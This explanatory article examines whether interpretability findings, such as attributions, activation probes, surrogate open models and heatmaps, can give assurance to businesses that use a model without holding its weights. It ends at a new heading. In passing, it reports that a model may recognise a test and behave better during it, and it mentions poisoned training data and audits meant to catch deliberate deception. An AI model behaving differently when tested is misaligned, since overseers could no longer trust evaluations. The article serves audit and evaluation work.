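# Can findings about a model's internals serve as assurance for businesses that do not hold its weights?

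## What a deployer can see of a model, and what would count as assurance

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. For each new message, the model uses its weights to compute more numbers from the text, called activations, layer by layer until it has a probability for every possible next token. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies weights and activations to find out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does.

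Much of that research assumes access to the model's internals, which most businesses do not have. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes running another company's model without its weights as the most common position in practice for anyone who has to work out what an AI system did.

Suppose a firm that sells kitchen appliances online builds a customer-service agent that answers questions, looks up orders and pays refunds of up to £100. The agent's language model comes from a provider, the company that trained the model and holds its weights. A host, which may be the provider or a cloud company, runs the model on its servers and answers requests through an interface. The firm is the deployer, because it uses the model in its own product. It writes the agent's standing instructions (the system prompt), owns the order database and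 the refund tool, and keeps the logs. It can observe the model only through the text it sends and the text it gets back.

Now suppose the provider offers a detector that uses the model's activations to flag customers who are trying to trick the agent into a payout, and says the detector is accurate. Whether the firm can justify raising the refund limit to £500 on that basis depends first on how much it can check for itself.

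### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out levels of access that later work has largely kept. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists in more detail what each level includes.

| Access | What the holder gets | What the holder can do with it |
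|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Test reports, descriptions of training data, deployment settings | Look for gaps in the provider's account and design better tests; compute nothing from the model itself |
| Black-box | Outputs for any input the holder chooses | Measure error rates; see how the answer changes when part of a message changes |
| Grey-box | Some internal numbers, such as log-probabilities and sometimes activations | Read probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated runs; train and run a probe, if activations are included |
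| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients (how far a small change in each number would move the output) | All of the above, and alter an internal state to see what happens |

Grey-box access varies in how much of the model it exposes. An interface may return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, and still hide every activation. It therefore helps to specify which numbers someone can read and which they can change. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights. This matters for the firm because it allows a model to be inspected by someone who does not own it.

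Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" in a second, potentially confusing sense, for a deployer that holds logs, prompts and tool records but nothing from inside the model. In the terms of Casper and colleagues, this deployer has black-box access to the model and a full view of the system around it. That view is valuable in the hypothetical incident that Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through, where a financial firm's bought-in assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can match its logs against the documents the assistant retrieved and replay the parts it controls, but only the provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator with only outputs has to reconstruct the cause from a stand-in model, and reaches a much less confident conclusion.

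*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the very system under audit. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that this evidence is thin, because nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs, and a provider that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, add that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Black-box tests are therefore shallower than findings about internals, but they examine the right model, whereas the deployer has to take someone's word about which model the internal findings describe.

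### What a provider might hand over

The simplest finding is an attribution, a score for how much a part of an input contributed to an output. One way to calculate it is to remove that part and run the model again. Suppose a customer writes "The kettle arrived cracked and I want my money back", and the agent offers a refund in 80 of 100 runs. Without the words "arrived cracked", it offers a refund in 35 of 100, so those words score 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. If it still offers 78 refunds without "the kettle", that phrase scores 0.02. The firm can do this on its own with black-box access and enough repeated runs.

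Deleting one part of the input at a time can miss parts that matter jointly. If the customer had also mentioned a leak, removing either complaint alone might change little, and both would score near zero even though together they determined the output. Better-known methods such as LIME and SHAP vary many parts of the input and fit a simple model to the results. Barez and colleagues warn that different attribution methods can disagree substantially about the same output, and that all of them show which inputs matter but not how the model uses them.

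The provider's detector is most likely a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. To build one, researchers collect messages that they have labelled as fraudulent or honest, run them through the model, record the activations at one layer, and fit a set of weights that separates the two groups. The model itself does not change. For a new message with activations h, a linear probe computes

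score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here w holds one learned weight for each activation in h, b is a learned constant, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. In practice h has thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Let h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), w = (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) and b = −0.5. Then w·h = 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.7, adding b gives 1.2, and the sigmoid turns 1.2 into a score of about 0.77. Whoever sets the threshold decides whether 0.77 is high enough to stop a refund.

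A probe finds only the property that somebody labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, so that h ≈ Dz. The columns of D are directions in the activations, and z says how strongly each direction is present. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

in which the first term punishes a poor reconstruction, the second punishes using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance. The dictionary is usually several times longer than h, and some versions allow only a few dozen entries to be active for any token. Each entry is a candidate feature, a direction taken to stand for a concept. To name it, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and writes a label such as "request for a refund".

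The label on a feature is a guess from examples, and how much a seller promises by calling something a "feature" depends on the definition. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour connected with that concept. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, defines a feature as a subspace of the model's representations, whether or not that subspace means anything. Joshi and colleagues also note that many different dictionaries can score about equally well on the training objective, so a low reconstruction error does not show that researchers have found the model's own units.

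The last kind of finding is a written description of activations. Researchers feed the activations into a language model, sometimes the same one that produced them, and prompt or train it to answer questions about them in plain words. An answer might be "the speaker is probably lying about the delivery date", which a customer-service manager can use far more easily than a list of numbers. Barez and colleagues caution that such methods mainly show what someone can decode from the activations and do not establish whether the model uses that information.

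### Faithfulness

Errors in any of these findings are hard to notice, because a wrong finding reads just as well as a right one. The firm needs faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the model's behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes this from plausibility, because an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computation that led to the output. Suppose the agent refuses a refund and then tells the customer that the 30-day return period has run out. That explanation is plausible whenever the period has run out, but it is faithful only if the agent refused because of the date.

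Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers rely on proxies, which can disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes one that needs only black-box access. An observer sees the model's answer, with and without the explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a slightly altered question. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate. An earlier paper, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), argues against tests that look only at outputs, because they compare a model's outputs with its other outputs and so measure whether the model is consistent with itself.

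Barez and colleagues suggest altering the component identified in the explanation, measuring how much the behaviour changes, and checking whether the highest-scoring components change it most. This meets the objection but requires white-box access. The prediction test is still useful to the firm, which mainly wants to predict the agent's behaviour. But good predictions on similar questions are weak grounds for trusting the explanation on a kind of message that nobody has tested.

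### Matching the claim to the evidence

Even a careful finding can support only certain claims. Joshi and colleagues use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort claims about model internals by the kind of causal evidence they need. They worry that researchers often gather one kind of evidence but word their conclusions as though they had a stronger kind.

A probe's score tends to be high when a message is fraudulent, which is evidence of an association. But the probe may have picked up something that merely occurred alongside fraud in the training examples, such as long messages or an angry tone. The agent also may not use the information at all.

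Researchers have to change the model's activations to learn whether the information affects what the agent does. One method erases the probe's direction from the activations by subtracting (h·w / w·w) w. In the example above, h·w is 1.7 and w·w is 1.96, so the activations become roughly (0.96, −1.35, 1.02) and h·w drops to zero. The model then finishes its computation from the altered numbers. If the agent now pays out on tricks that it used to refuse, what the researchers erased mattered to those refusals. If nothing changes, the agent may still be using a second copy of the information held elsewhere in the model. The reverse test copies the state from a fraudulent message into an honest one to see whether that is enough to produce a refusal. Even if it is, the state may not be necessary, because other computations may produce the same refusal.

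A single customer's complaint calls for evidence about her own case, which an average effect over a thousand test messages does not provide. If she says the agent turned down her honest claim because it took her for a fraudster, someone would have to establish what the agent would have done with her message had that one internal state been different, and say what they held fixed while changing it. Joshi and colleagues regard such counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and a sound answer would cover only that one run of the model.

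| Claim | Kind of evidence | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| "Fraud attempts can be read off the activations" | Association | Probe accuracy on messages that played no part in training it |
| "Changing this state changes how often the agent refuses" | Intervention | Altering the state across a set of test messages |
| "The agent refused this customer because of this state" | What would have happened otherwise | Her own case with the state altered and the rest specified |

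Weaker evidence is sometimes enough. If the firm only wants to hold suspicious messages for human review, an association will do, provided it also holds for the firm's own customers. But if the firm writes to tell a customer why she got no refund, it is making the claim in the bottom row, which probe accuracy does not support. Attribution by deletion is somewhat different because it changes the input text rather than the model's internals. It can show that removing a phrase changes the answer, but not what the phrase did inside the model.

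### Assurance

Safety engineers define assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim, a wording that *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) adopts. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) breaks it into a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects them. A firm might claim that, over the next quarter, the detector will catch at least 95 per cent of attempts to trick its agent and flag no more than one honest customer in a thousand. The provider's evidence is a set of test results for a particular model, under particular conditions, on a particular sample, with a particular measure of success. The argument has to show that each of these corresponds to what happens in the firm's shop. Without a sound argument, the firm would have only the appearance of assurance,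 since the provider may have tested the detector on fraudsters writing in English about bank accounts when the firm's write in Polish about blenders.

An argument of this kind also goes out of date. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, recommends that an assurance case specify the system and model versions, the tasks and operating conditions it covers, and the changes that require new validation. The advice also applies to a refund agent with little adjustment.

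In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that regulation now presumes evidence that outside verifiers lack the access to gather. They call a safety claim fragile if no independent party can reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence does not support the step from evidence to claim. A fragile claim may well be true. The provider's detector, for example, may be excellent, but the firm would have no good grounds for thinking so.

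Assurance also comes in degrees. Auditors in other industries distinguish limited from reasonable assurance, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels for the leading AI companies, based partly on how much access auditors have. At the lowest level, auditors work for some weeks through an interface and take much of the company's account on trust. At the second, they spend months with grey-box access and verify that the model they are examining is the one in service. They get white-box access only at the third level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that level very difficult at best and the fourth, which is designed to catch deliberate deception, infeasible. They estimated that the cheapest audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. A seller of kettles will not pay that to check one supplier, so it will usually depend on an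 audit that somebody else commissioned.

### Four questions to ask of a finding

Whether the firm may rely on the detector depends on four questions, and a good answer to one does not make up for a bad answer to another.

Is the finding faithful to how the model works? The detector might respond to something that only resembles attempted fraud, and the provider might claim more than the tests could show. Saying that the detector "detects fraudulent messages" requires less evidence than saying that it "reads the customer's intent as the model understands it".

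A deployer may not know whether the host serves the same model that the researchers examined. Providers can update a model without telling anyone, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun count such updates among the main obstacles to reproducing what a system did. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, similarly reports that the configuration a vendor benchmarks and the one a developer can deploy "are not the same object". Probes are especially vulnerable to such differences because a probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one particular model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

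A finding about a model's internals has no value for a business's decision if it would never change that decision. When a customer requests a refund, the firm must decide whether to pay, refuse or pass the case to a person. A heatmap over the customer's message may be perfectly faithful and still not help the refund team spot fraud. To test whether an explanation helps, the firm could adapt a measure from Barez and colleagues, which takes the share of people's predictions that are correct with the explanation and subtracts the share that are correct without it.

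The firm can test part of the provider's claim by sending the agent messages that it already knows should or should not set off the alarm, and counting the alarms. Finding out what the alarm responds to requires the activations, which belong to the company selling the detector. Brundage and colleagues think that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

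## Explaining a closed model by studying an open one

A firm that cannot examine the internals of its agent's model could study an open model instead. Meta, Alibaba and other companies publish the weights of some of their language models, and anyone with a suitable graphics processor can run these models, record their activations and train probes on them. If the open model handled refund requests in the same way as the closed model behind the agent, the firm would have white-box evidence that it had gathered without relying on the provider. The weakness is that this evidence would come from a model the agent does not use.

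*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that weakness matters. The study came out of Meta in the summer and was revised in November. It calls the open model a surrogate, and surrogate fidelity is how closely a measurement on the surrogate matches the same measurement on the closed model.

### What two log-probabilities reveal about a hidden layer

Most of the study uses questions with only two possible answers, because these let a black-box user recover one number from the model's last layer. Just before a language model picks its next token, it has computed a list of activations, z. Its weights include a matching list u for every token in its vocabulary. The model scores each token t by z·u_t and turns the scores into probabilities:

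P(t) = exp(z·u_t) / C, where C is the sum of exp(z·u_s) over every token s.

Taking logarithms gives log P(t) = z·u_t − log C. Since C is the same for every token, it disappears when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z·(u_true − u_false) = z·v.

This difference, ℓ, is the log-odds of "true" against "false". Divided by the fixed length of v, it is also the projection of z onto the direction that separates the two answers. The user never sees z or v but can calculate their dot product from two numbers that some interfaces return. The identity is exact for one pair of tokens. It becomes a close approximation when Chlenski and colleagues add together the probabilities of several spellings of each answer, such as "True" and "TRUE".

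The attribution of a sentence is defined as the drop in log-odds when it is deleted, ℓ(with the sentence) − ℓ(without it). This equals Δz·v, where Δz is the difference between the last-layer states with and without the sentence.

Suppose the kettle firm gives a model its returns policy and asks it to answer "true" or "false" to the claim that a customer whose kettle cracked after two months can have a refund. With three activations instead of thousands, let z = (2.0, 1.0, −1.0) and v = (0.8, 0.6, −0.4). The log-odds are then ℓ = 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.6, or odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of "true". An interface might report this as log-probabilities of −0.2 for "true" and −2.8 for "false". If the firm deletes the sentence "We refund faulty goods for up to a year", z becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the log-odds fall to 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5. The sentence's attribution is therefore 2.6 − 0.5 = 2.1.

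Deleting an instruction to be polite might change z by (3.0, −3.0, 1.5), about twice as far, but the instruction's attribution is zero because 2.4 − 1.8 − 0.6 = 0. An attribution depends on both how far a deletion moves the last layer and whether that movement points along v.

An open model could give the same answer as the closed model, with the same log-odds, but mostly because of a different sentence, such as one about unwanted gifts. A firm that compared only the answers would not notice this difference.

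### Eleven models and 27,516 deletions

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from four families. They ran five open models themselves: Meta's Llama 3.1-8B and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They reached the other six through interfaces that return log-probabilities. These were three larger Llama models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The larger Llama models also have public weights, so the firm could not get the weights of only three of the six. Of the 55 possible pairs, 30 combine a locally run model with a hosted one.

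The main test was BoolQ, a set of short passages, each with a true-or-false question. The researchers split its 3,270 prompts into 27,516 segments, mostly sentences, and deleted one segment at a time. They repeated the comparison on ANLI (judging whether one text follows from another), WinoGrande (filling a blank from two options) and RACE (multiple-choice reading questions from exams).

For BoolQ, the paper reports two squared correlations. Prediction fidelity compares two models' log-odds across prompts, and attribution fidelity compares their attributions across all the deleted segments. A value of 1 means one model's numbers are an exact linear function of the other's, and 0 means the two sets of numbers have no linear relationship.

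Over all 55 pairs, the median was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. For the 30 pairs in which an open model stood in for a hosted one, as it would for the firm, the medians were 0.669 and 0.404. At that level, the surrogate's scores account for about two fifths of the variation in the hosted model's scores. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the attribution median for all pairs dropped to 0.168, while the prediction median barely changed. Words highlighted using a surrogate are therefore much weaker evidence about the hosted model than highlighted sentences.

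Random variation in the hosted models explains almost none of this shortfall. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times and calculated that even the noisiest pair could have reached 0.913. They also tested how much two models would agree if neither responded to what a segment said, by shuffling attributions among segments that had the same role and position, in prompts where each model gave the same answer. Agreement was still 0.175, nearly all of it from deleting the question itself, which pushes any model away from its answer. On passage sentences alone, agreement was 0.404 without shuffling and 0.017 with it, so the models do share some response to content.

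The firm might also hope to tune the agent's system prompt on an open model first. On 400 ANLI prompts, the researchers replaced the system prompt with each of ten alternatives and compared how far each change shifted the models' log-odds. Even between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from one provider, agreement on the shifts was only 0.095, although agreement on the log-odds themselves was 0.840. An instruction that makes an open model stricter about refunds may therefore affect the closed one quite differently.

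### Agreement within each answer

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 suggests that models often reach the same answers for different reasons. But part of the gap comes from how the prediction score works, as the BoolQ medians show when the prompts are split by correct answer.

| BoolQ prompts | Predictions, all pairs | Attributions, all pairs | Predictions, open with hosted | Attributions, open with hosted |
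|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 0.150 | 0.489 |

A small example shows why the prediction score falls. Suppose an open model gives log-odds of 4, 6, 4 and 6 to four questions whose answer is "true", and the closed model gives 4, 4, 6 and 6. The squared correlation across these four questions is zero. If we add four "false" questions with the same numbers made negative, the squared correlation across all eight is 0.92, only because both models can tell true from false. Most of this effect is absent from attributions, because each is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so whatever the right answer adds to both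 cancels out.

The last two rows need careful reading because keeping only the questions that both models got right removes the cases where they differ most, which can lower a correlation by itself. Chlenski and colleagues offer the comparison as a diagnostic to read beside the pooled figures, but it is still evidence against any general rule that models agree more on answers than on reasons. The attribution score is the steadier of the two scores, staying between 0.43 and 0.56 over all pairs however the prompts are split. It is also the score relevant to whether an explanation of one model can be borrowed for another.

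Agreement on answers is still a good way to choose among surrogates. Across the 55 pairs, ranking by prediction fidelity gives nearly the same order as ranking by attribution fidelity (rank correlation 0.94). The firm could choose its open model by prediction fidelity, which is easier to measure, as long as it does not report that figure as the reliability of the explanations.

### Internal measurements that match and explain little

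The comparison so far has not required access to the hosted models' internals. But the reason to study an open model is to see its internals, and the best-known internal measurement is attention. At each layer, attention weights determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and people often present a map of these weights as an explanation of the output.

Attention patterns matched closely among the five open models. With attention averaged over all layers, the median squared correlation between two models was 0.904, and the lowest was 0.747. Yet one model's attention accounted for only 0.002 of the variation in another model's attributions. That comparison is a little unfair, because attention weights are never negative, while a sentence can push an answer either way. When the direction of the attributions was ignored, average attention accounted for 0.20 of the variation in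 their size over all segments, and at most 0.14 on passage sentences. Average attention is therefore a weak guide to how much a sentence matters and gives almost no information about which answer it favours.

The attention signal, which requires white-box access, is stable from model to model but a poor guide to causes, whereas deleting text requires only an interface and directly measures that text's effect on the output. Chlenski and colleagues call this an access-validity inversion. A firm that found near-identical attention maps in two open models would be wrong to infer that its closed model reasons the same way.

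Another internal measurement, the distance a deletion moves the last layer, fared better in the revised version of *Surrogate Fidelity*. The earlier abstract described both this distance and attention as stable but only weakly predictive, while the November abstract names only attention. Over all segments, the distance explains just 0.108 of the size of another model's attributions, because deleting an instruction, such as the politeness instruction in the example above, moves every model's last layer a long way without changing its answer. On passage sentences, it explains 0.425. The direction of the movement, which decides whether a sentence helps or hurts an answer, matches poorly in both cases.

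Chlenski and colleagues did not test whether a probe or a sparse-autoencoder feature transfers from one model to another. They leave both to later work and suspect that features may transfer badly, because autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points do not find all the same features. The study therefore doesn't show the firm that wants a fraud detector whether a probe trained on an open model reveals anything about the closed one.

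### Checking a stand-in before relying on it

Even with an average of 0.404, a surrogate could still work well in many cases. To cut costs, researchers were already using small proxy models to approximate the predictions or attributions of expensive ones, often after training the proxy to imitate its target. If the firm's agent handles 50,000 messages a month and each prompt has 12 sentences, running every prompt in full and then with each sentence deleted in turn takes 650,000 calls to the closed model. Testing an open model against the closed one on 300 messages takes 3,900. If the two agree well enough on those messages, the firm can use the open model for the rest, on its own hardware.

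How closely the open model must match the closed one depends on the use. Someone who wants to know which policy sentence usually drives refunds can accept more disagreement between the two than someone answering a complaint. A match rate of 82 per cent on 300 messages would carry a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The firm would have to draw those messages from its own traffic, in the languages its customers write in.

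Chlenski and colleagues found that the surrogate's own scores can help identify the prompts on which it will agree with the closed model. They defined the surrogate's "support" on a prompt as the attribution of the passage sentence that most favoured its answer. On the third of BoolQ prompts where support was highest, the surrogate, Qwen2.5-14B, and the closed model, GPT-4o, had the same most influential passage sentence 82 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent on the rest. Chance would give 29 per cent on the top third, and picking the sentence that shared most words with the question gave 63 per cent, so part of the success doesn't require a model.

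The pattern held for all six hosted models, and again with Llama 3.1-8B as the surrogate. A model can have high confidence in an answer that does not rest on any one sentence, and the surrogate's confidence did not work in place of support. Selecting the third of answers in which the surrogate was most confident did not raise the match rate for any of the twelve combinations.

This screen works mainly for answers that a passage states outright. In at least 82 per cent of the top-third prompts, the surrogate answered "true". A "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, which deleting text cannot reveal. If the agent refused a refund because the customer supplied no proof of purchase, deletions would not reveal that reason either.

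Errors that Qwen does not share are a more serious problem. When a hosted model and Qwen made the same mistake, they shared a top sentence on 66 to 80 per cent of Qwen's high-support prompts. When only the hosted model was wrong, the rate fell to between 40 and 49 per cent, no higher than on prompts that had failed the screen. A firm is most likely to want an explanation when its agent has made a mistake, and the surrogate then helps only if it makes the same mistake.

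A successful check can also go out of date. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in five repeat runs, but those results correlated at only 0.925 with a run from about two months earlier. Chlenski and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the hosted service. The surrogate would not have revealed such a change, so the firm would have to repeat the comparison on a schedule.

### Which interfaces still return log-probabilities

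All these checks need log-probabilities from the closed model, and by late 2026 the leading providers were offering fewer of them. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave the log-probability settings out of a request unless they have turned the model's reasoning off. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If a firm's agent normally reasons before it answers, the checks would therefore test it in a mode that its customers do not use.

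The settings have also been unreliable. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability with reasoning off, but requesting two or more alternatives caused a server error. The log-odds calculation needs the log-probabilities of both answers, so the chosen token's alone is not enough.

Google withdrew log-probabilities from its Gemini 3.X models about a year after it began offering them for Gemini. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them on the company's cloud platform in July 2025. Developers later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that log-probability requests to two Gemini 3 models had stopped working from one day to the next. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether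 this was a bug, and the reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists Claude's log-probability settings as ignored and the matching response field as always empty.

This limits how far the Meta study's findings apply to current products. The study includes no models from the Claude, GPT-5 or GPT-6 families, and its closed models are generations behind those a firm would buy today. All its tasks end in a choice from a short list of labels, whereas a customer-service agent writes paragraphs and calls tools. Chlenski and colleagues say that open-ended text would need new scoring methods.

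Even an interface that returns log-probabilities may omit some that a study needs. The hosted models in the study returned them for only the 19 most likely tokens, so when a model was almost certain of one answer, the other could be missing. For pairs that included GPT-4.1, the researchers could typically use only three quarters of the segments, and the ones they had to exclude were those where a hosted model was most confident.

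Without log-probabilities, the firm can estimate log-odds from repeated runs. In the cracked kettle example, 80 refunds in 100 runs give estimated log-odds of log(80/20), or about 1.4, and 35 in 100 without the words "arrived cracked" give about −0.6, so the attribution to those words is 2.0. This works for close decisions. At log-odds of 10, the less likely answer turns up about once in 22,000 runs, so the firm could not detect a sentence that shifted the log-odds from 12 to 8. That may not matter to the firm, since customers would get the same answer either way, but it would also miss how close the agent had come to changing its answer.

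### Explaining the closed model directly

If the firm can measure the closed model's attributions well enough to test a surrogate, it can also use those attributions directly. They come from the deployed model, and the firm can recalculate them after any update without the provider's help. However, they give no information about the model's internals.

*Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post, argues for explaining language models with Shapley values, a method that divides credit for a model's output among the parts of its input. The post reasons that a language model is a classifier over its vocabulary, so a method that varies inputs and observes outputs applies to it as to any other classifier. For each part of the input, the method adds that part to many combinations of the others, records how much the output changes, and takes a weighted average of these changes.

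The Shapley value gives credit to parts that matter jointly, such as the crack and the leak, which deleting one part at a time would miss. Suppose the agent grants a refund in 80 per cent of runs with both complaints, 78 per cent with either one alone, and 35 per cent with neither. A complaint adds 0.78 − 0.35 = 0.43 when it comes first and 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 when it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 0.225, and the two complaints' values add up to 0.45, the full difference between having both complaints and having neither.

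The method requires many calls to the model. Twelve sentences have 4,096 combinations, so the method samples only some of them, which still takes at least a couple of hundred calls per explanation, according to the post. If the interface returns no log-probabilities and the firm estimates each refund rate from 100 runs, testing 200 combinations takes 20,000 calls for one message. The firm can make fewer calls by choosing a single output and recording only whether the model still gives it, but this detects a part's effect only when removing that part changes the most likely token.

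Longer outputs multiply the work again. Explaining a six-token reply to an eight-token question takes 48 scores, one for each pairing of an input token with an output token, though users can group tokens into phrases or sentences. They must also decide what counts as removing a part. Deleting "Leeds" from a complaint about a late delivery tests whether naming a town mattered, but may leave a sentence that no customer would write. Replacing it with "Bristol" keeps the sentence natural but tests only whether that particular town mattered.

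## Heatmaps shown to clinicians: does an explanation help its user catch a wrong model?

Suppose staff at the kettle firm approve large refunds, and they see the agent's recommendation beside the customer's message, with the phrases that most influenced the agent highlighted. The firm would want the highlighting to help staff overrule the agent when it is wrong. Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept an AI system's wrong answers. They have studied it closely in hospitals, where a clinician may see a model's diagnosis beside a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of an X-ray that most affected the model's output.

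### The 2023 experiment

In December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a randomised experiment in the medical journal JAMA. They surveyed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants online in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

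Miliard, in *JAMA research*, describes a main sequence of two cases without AI, which set a baseline, and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reports that 226 clinicians saw heatmaps with the predictions and 231 saw the predictions alone.

The biased models took shortcuts. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density, that go with old age.

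Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73 per cent accurate. The table shows how far accuracy moved from that baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps offset only 2.2 points of the harm from the biased model, and this difference was not statistically significant. They were also associated with a gain of 1.5 points when the model was sound. If heatmaps specifically helped clinicians recognise a bad model, the benefit should have been much larger with the biased model than with the sound one. Without heatmaps, most of the harm came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients did not have.

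Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the heatmaps to be obvious, with the model "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the illness, and had expected clinicians to notice. The heatmaps seem to have been faithful, in that the model did depend on irrelevant parts of the image, but they did not help the clinicians decide. An online survey may understate how carefully people look when a real patient is waiting, and the participants were younger than average, so the result does not show what would happen on a ward.

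### How software makes a heatmap

An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel, x, and computes a score S for each diagnosis. The simplest heatmap is the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which has one entry per pixel. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 would raise the pneumonia score by 0.03, that pixel's entry is 3. The software colours the pixels with the largest entries most strongly.

Grad-CAM, another common method, gives a coarser picture. The last pattern-detecting layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, A₁, A₂ and so on, and each grid records where one pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight, a, and calculates

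heatmap = max(0, a₁A₁ + a₂A₂ + …).

Suppose an X-ray has only four regions: left lung, right lung, ribs and spine. The grid for cloudy lung tissue is (2, 1, 0, 0) and the grid for thin bone is (0, 0, 1, 3). If the pneumonia score has a weight of 0.1 on cloudy tissue and 0.8 on thin bone, the heatmap is (0.2, 0.1, 0.8, 2.4). It is brightest over the spine, which should worry a doctor looking for pneumonia.

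Both methods need gradients, so they require white-box access. A hospital that uses the model only through an interface has to accept whatever heatmap the seller sends.

### Checking that a heatmap depends on the model

A heatmap can look convincing even when it barely depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests for this. One replaces the model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and redraws the heatmap at each step. This destroys what the model has learned, so a heatmap that reflects that learning should change.

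The other test shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a new model on them. The new model can only memorise which label goes with which image. If a heatmap looks the same for a model trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps barely changed as the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

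Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients over a series of scaled copies of the image. The shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed the damage. However, the correlation between the signed values had dropped to about zero almost immediately.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, reporting that the results depend on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop also passed. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it seemed. Passing doesn't prove much either, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still mislead people about what the model uses. A deployer can reasonably ask a seller for the results of such tests, but cannot run them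 without the weights.

### Shortcuts the user does not know about

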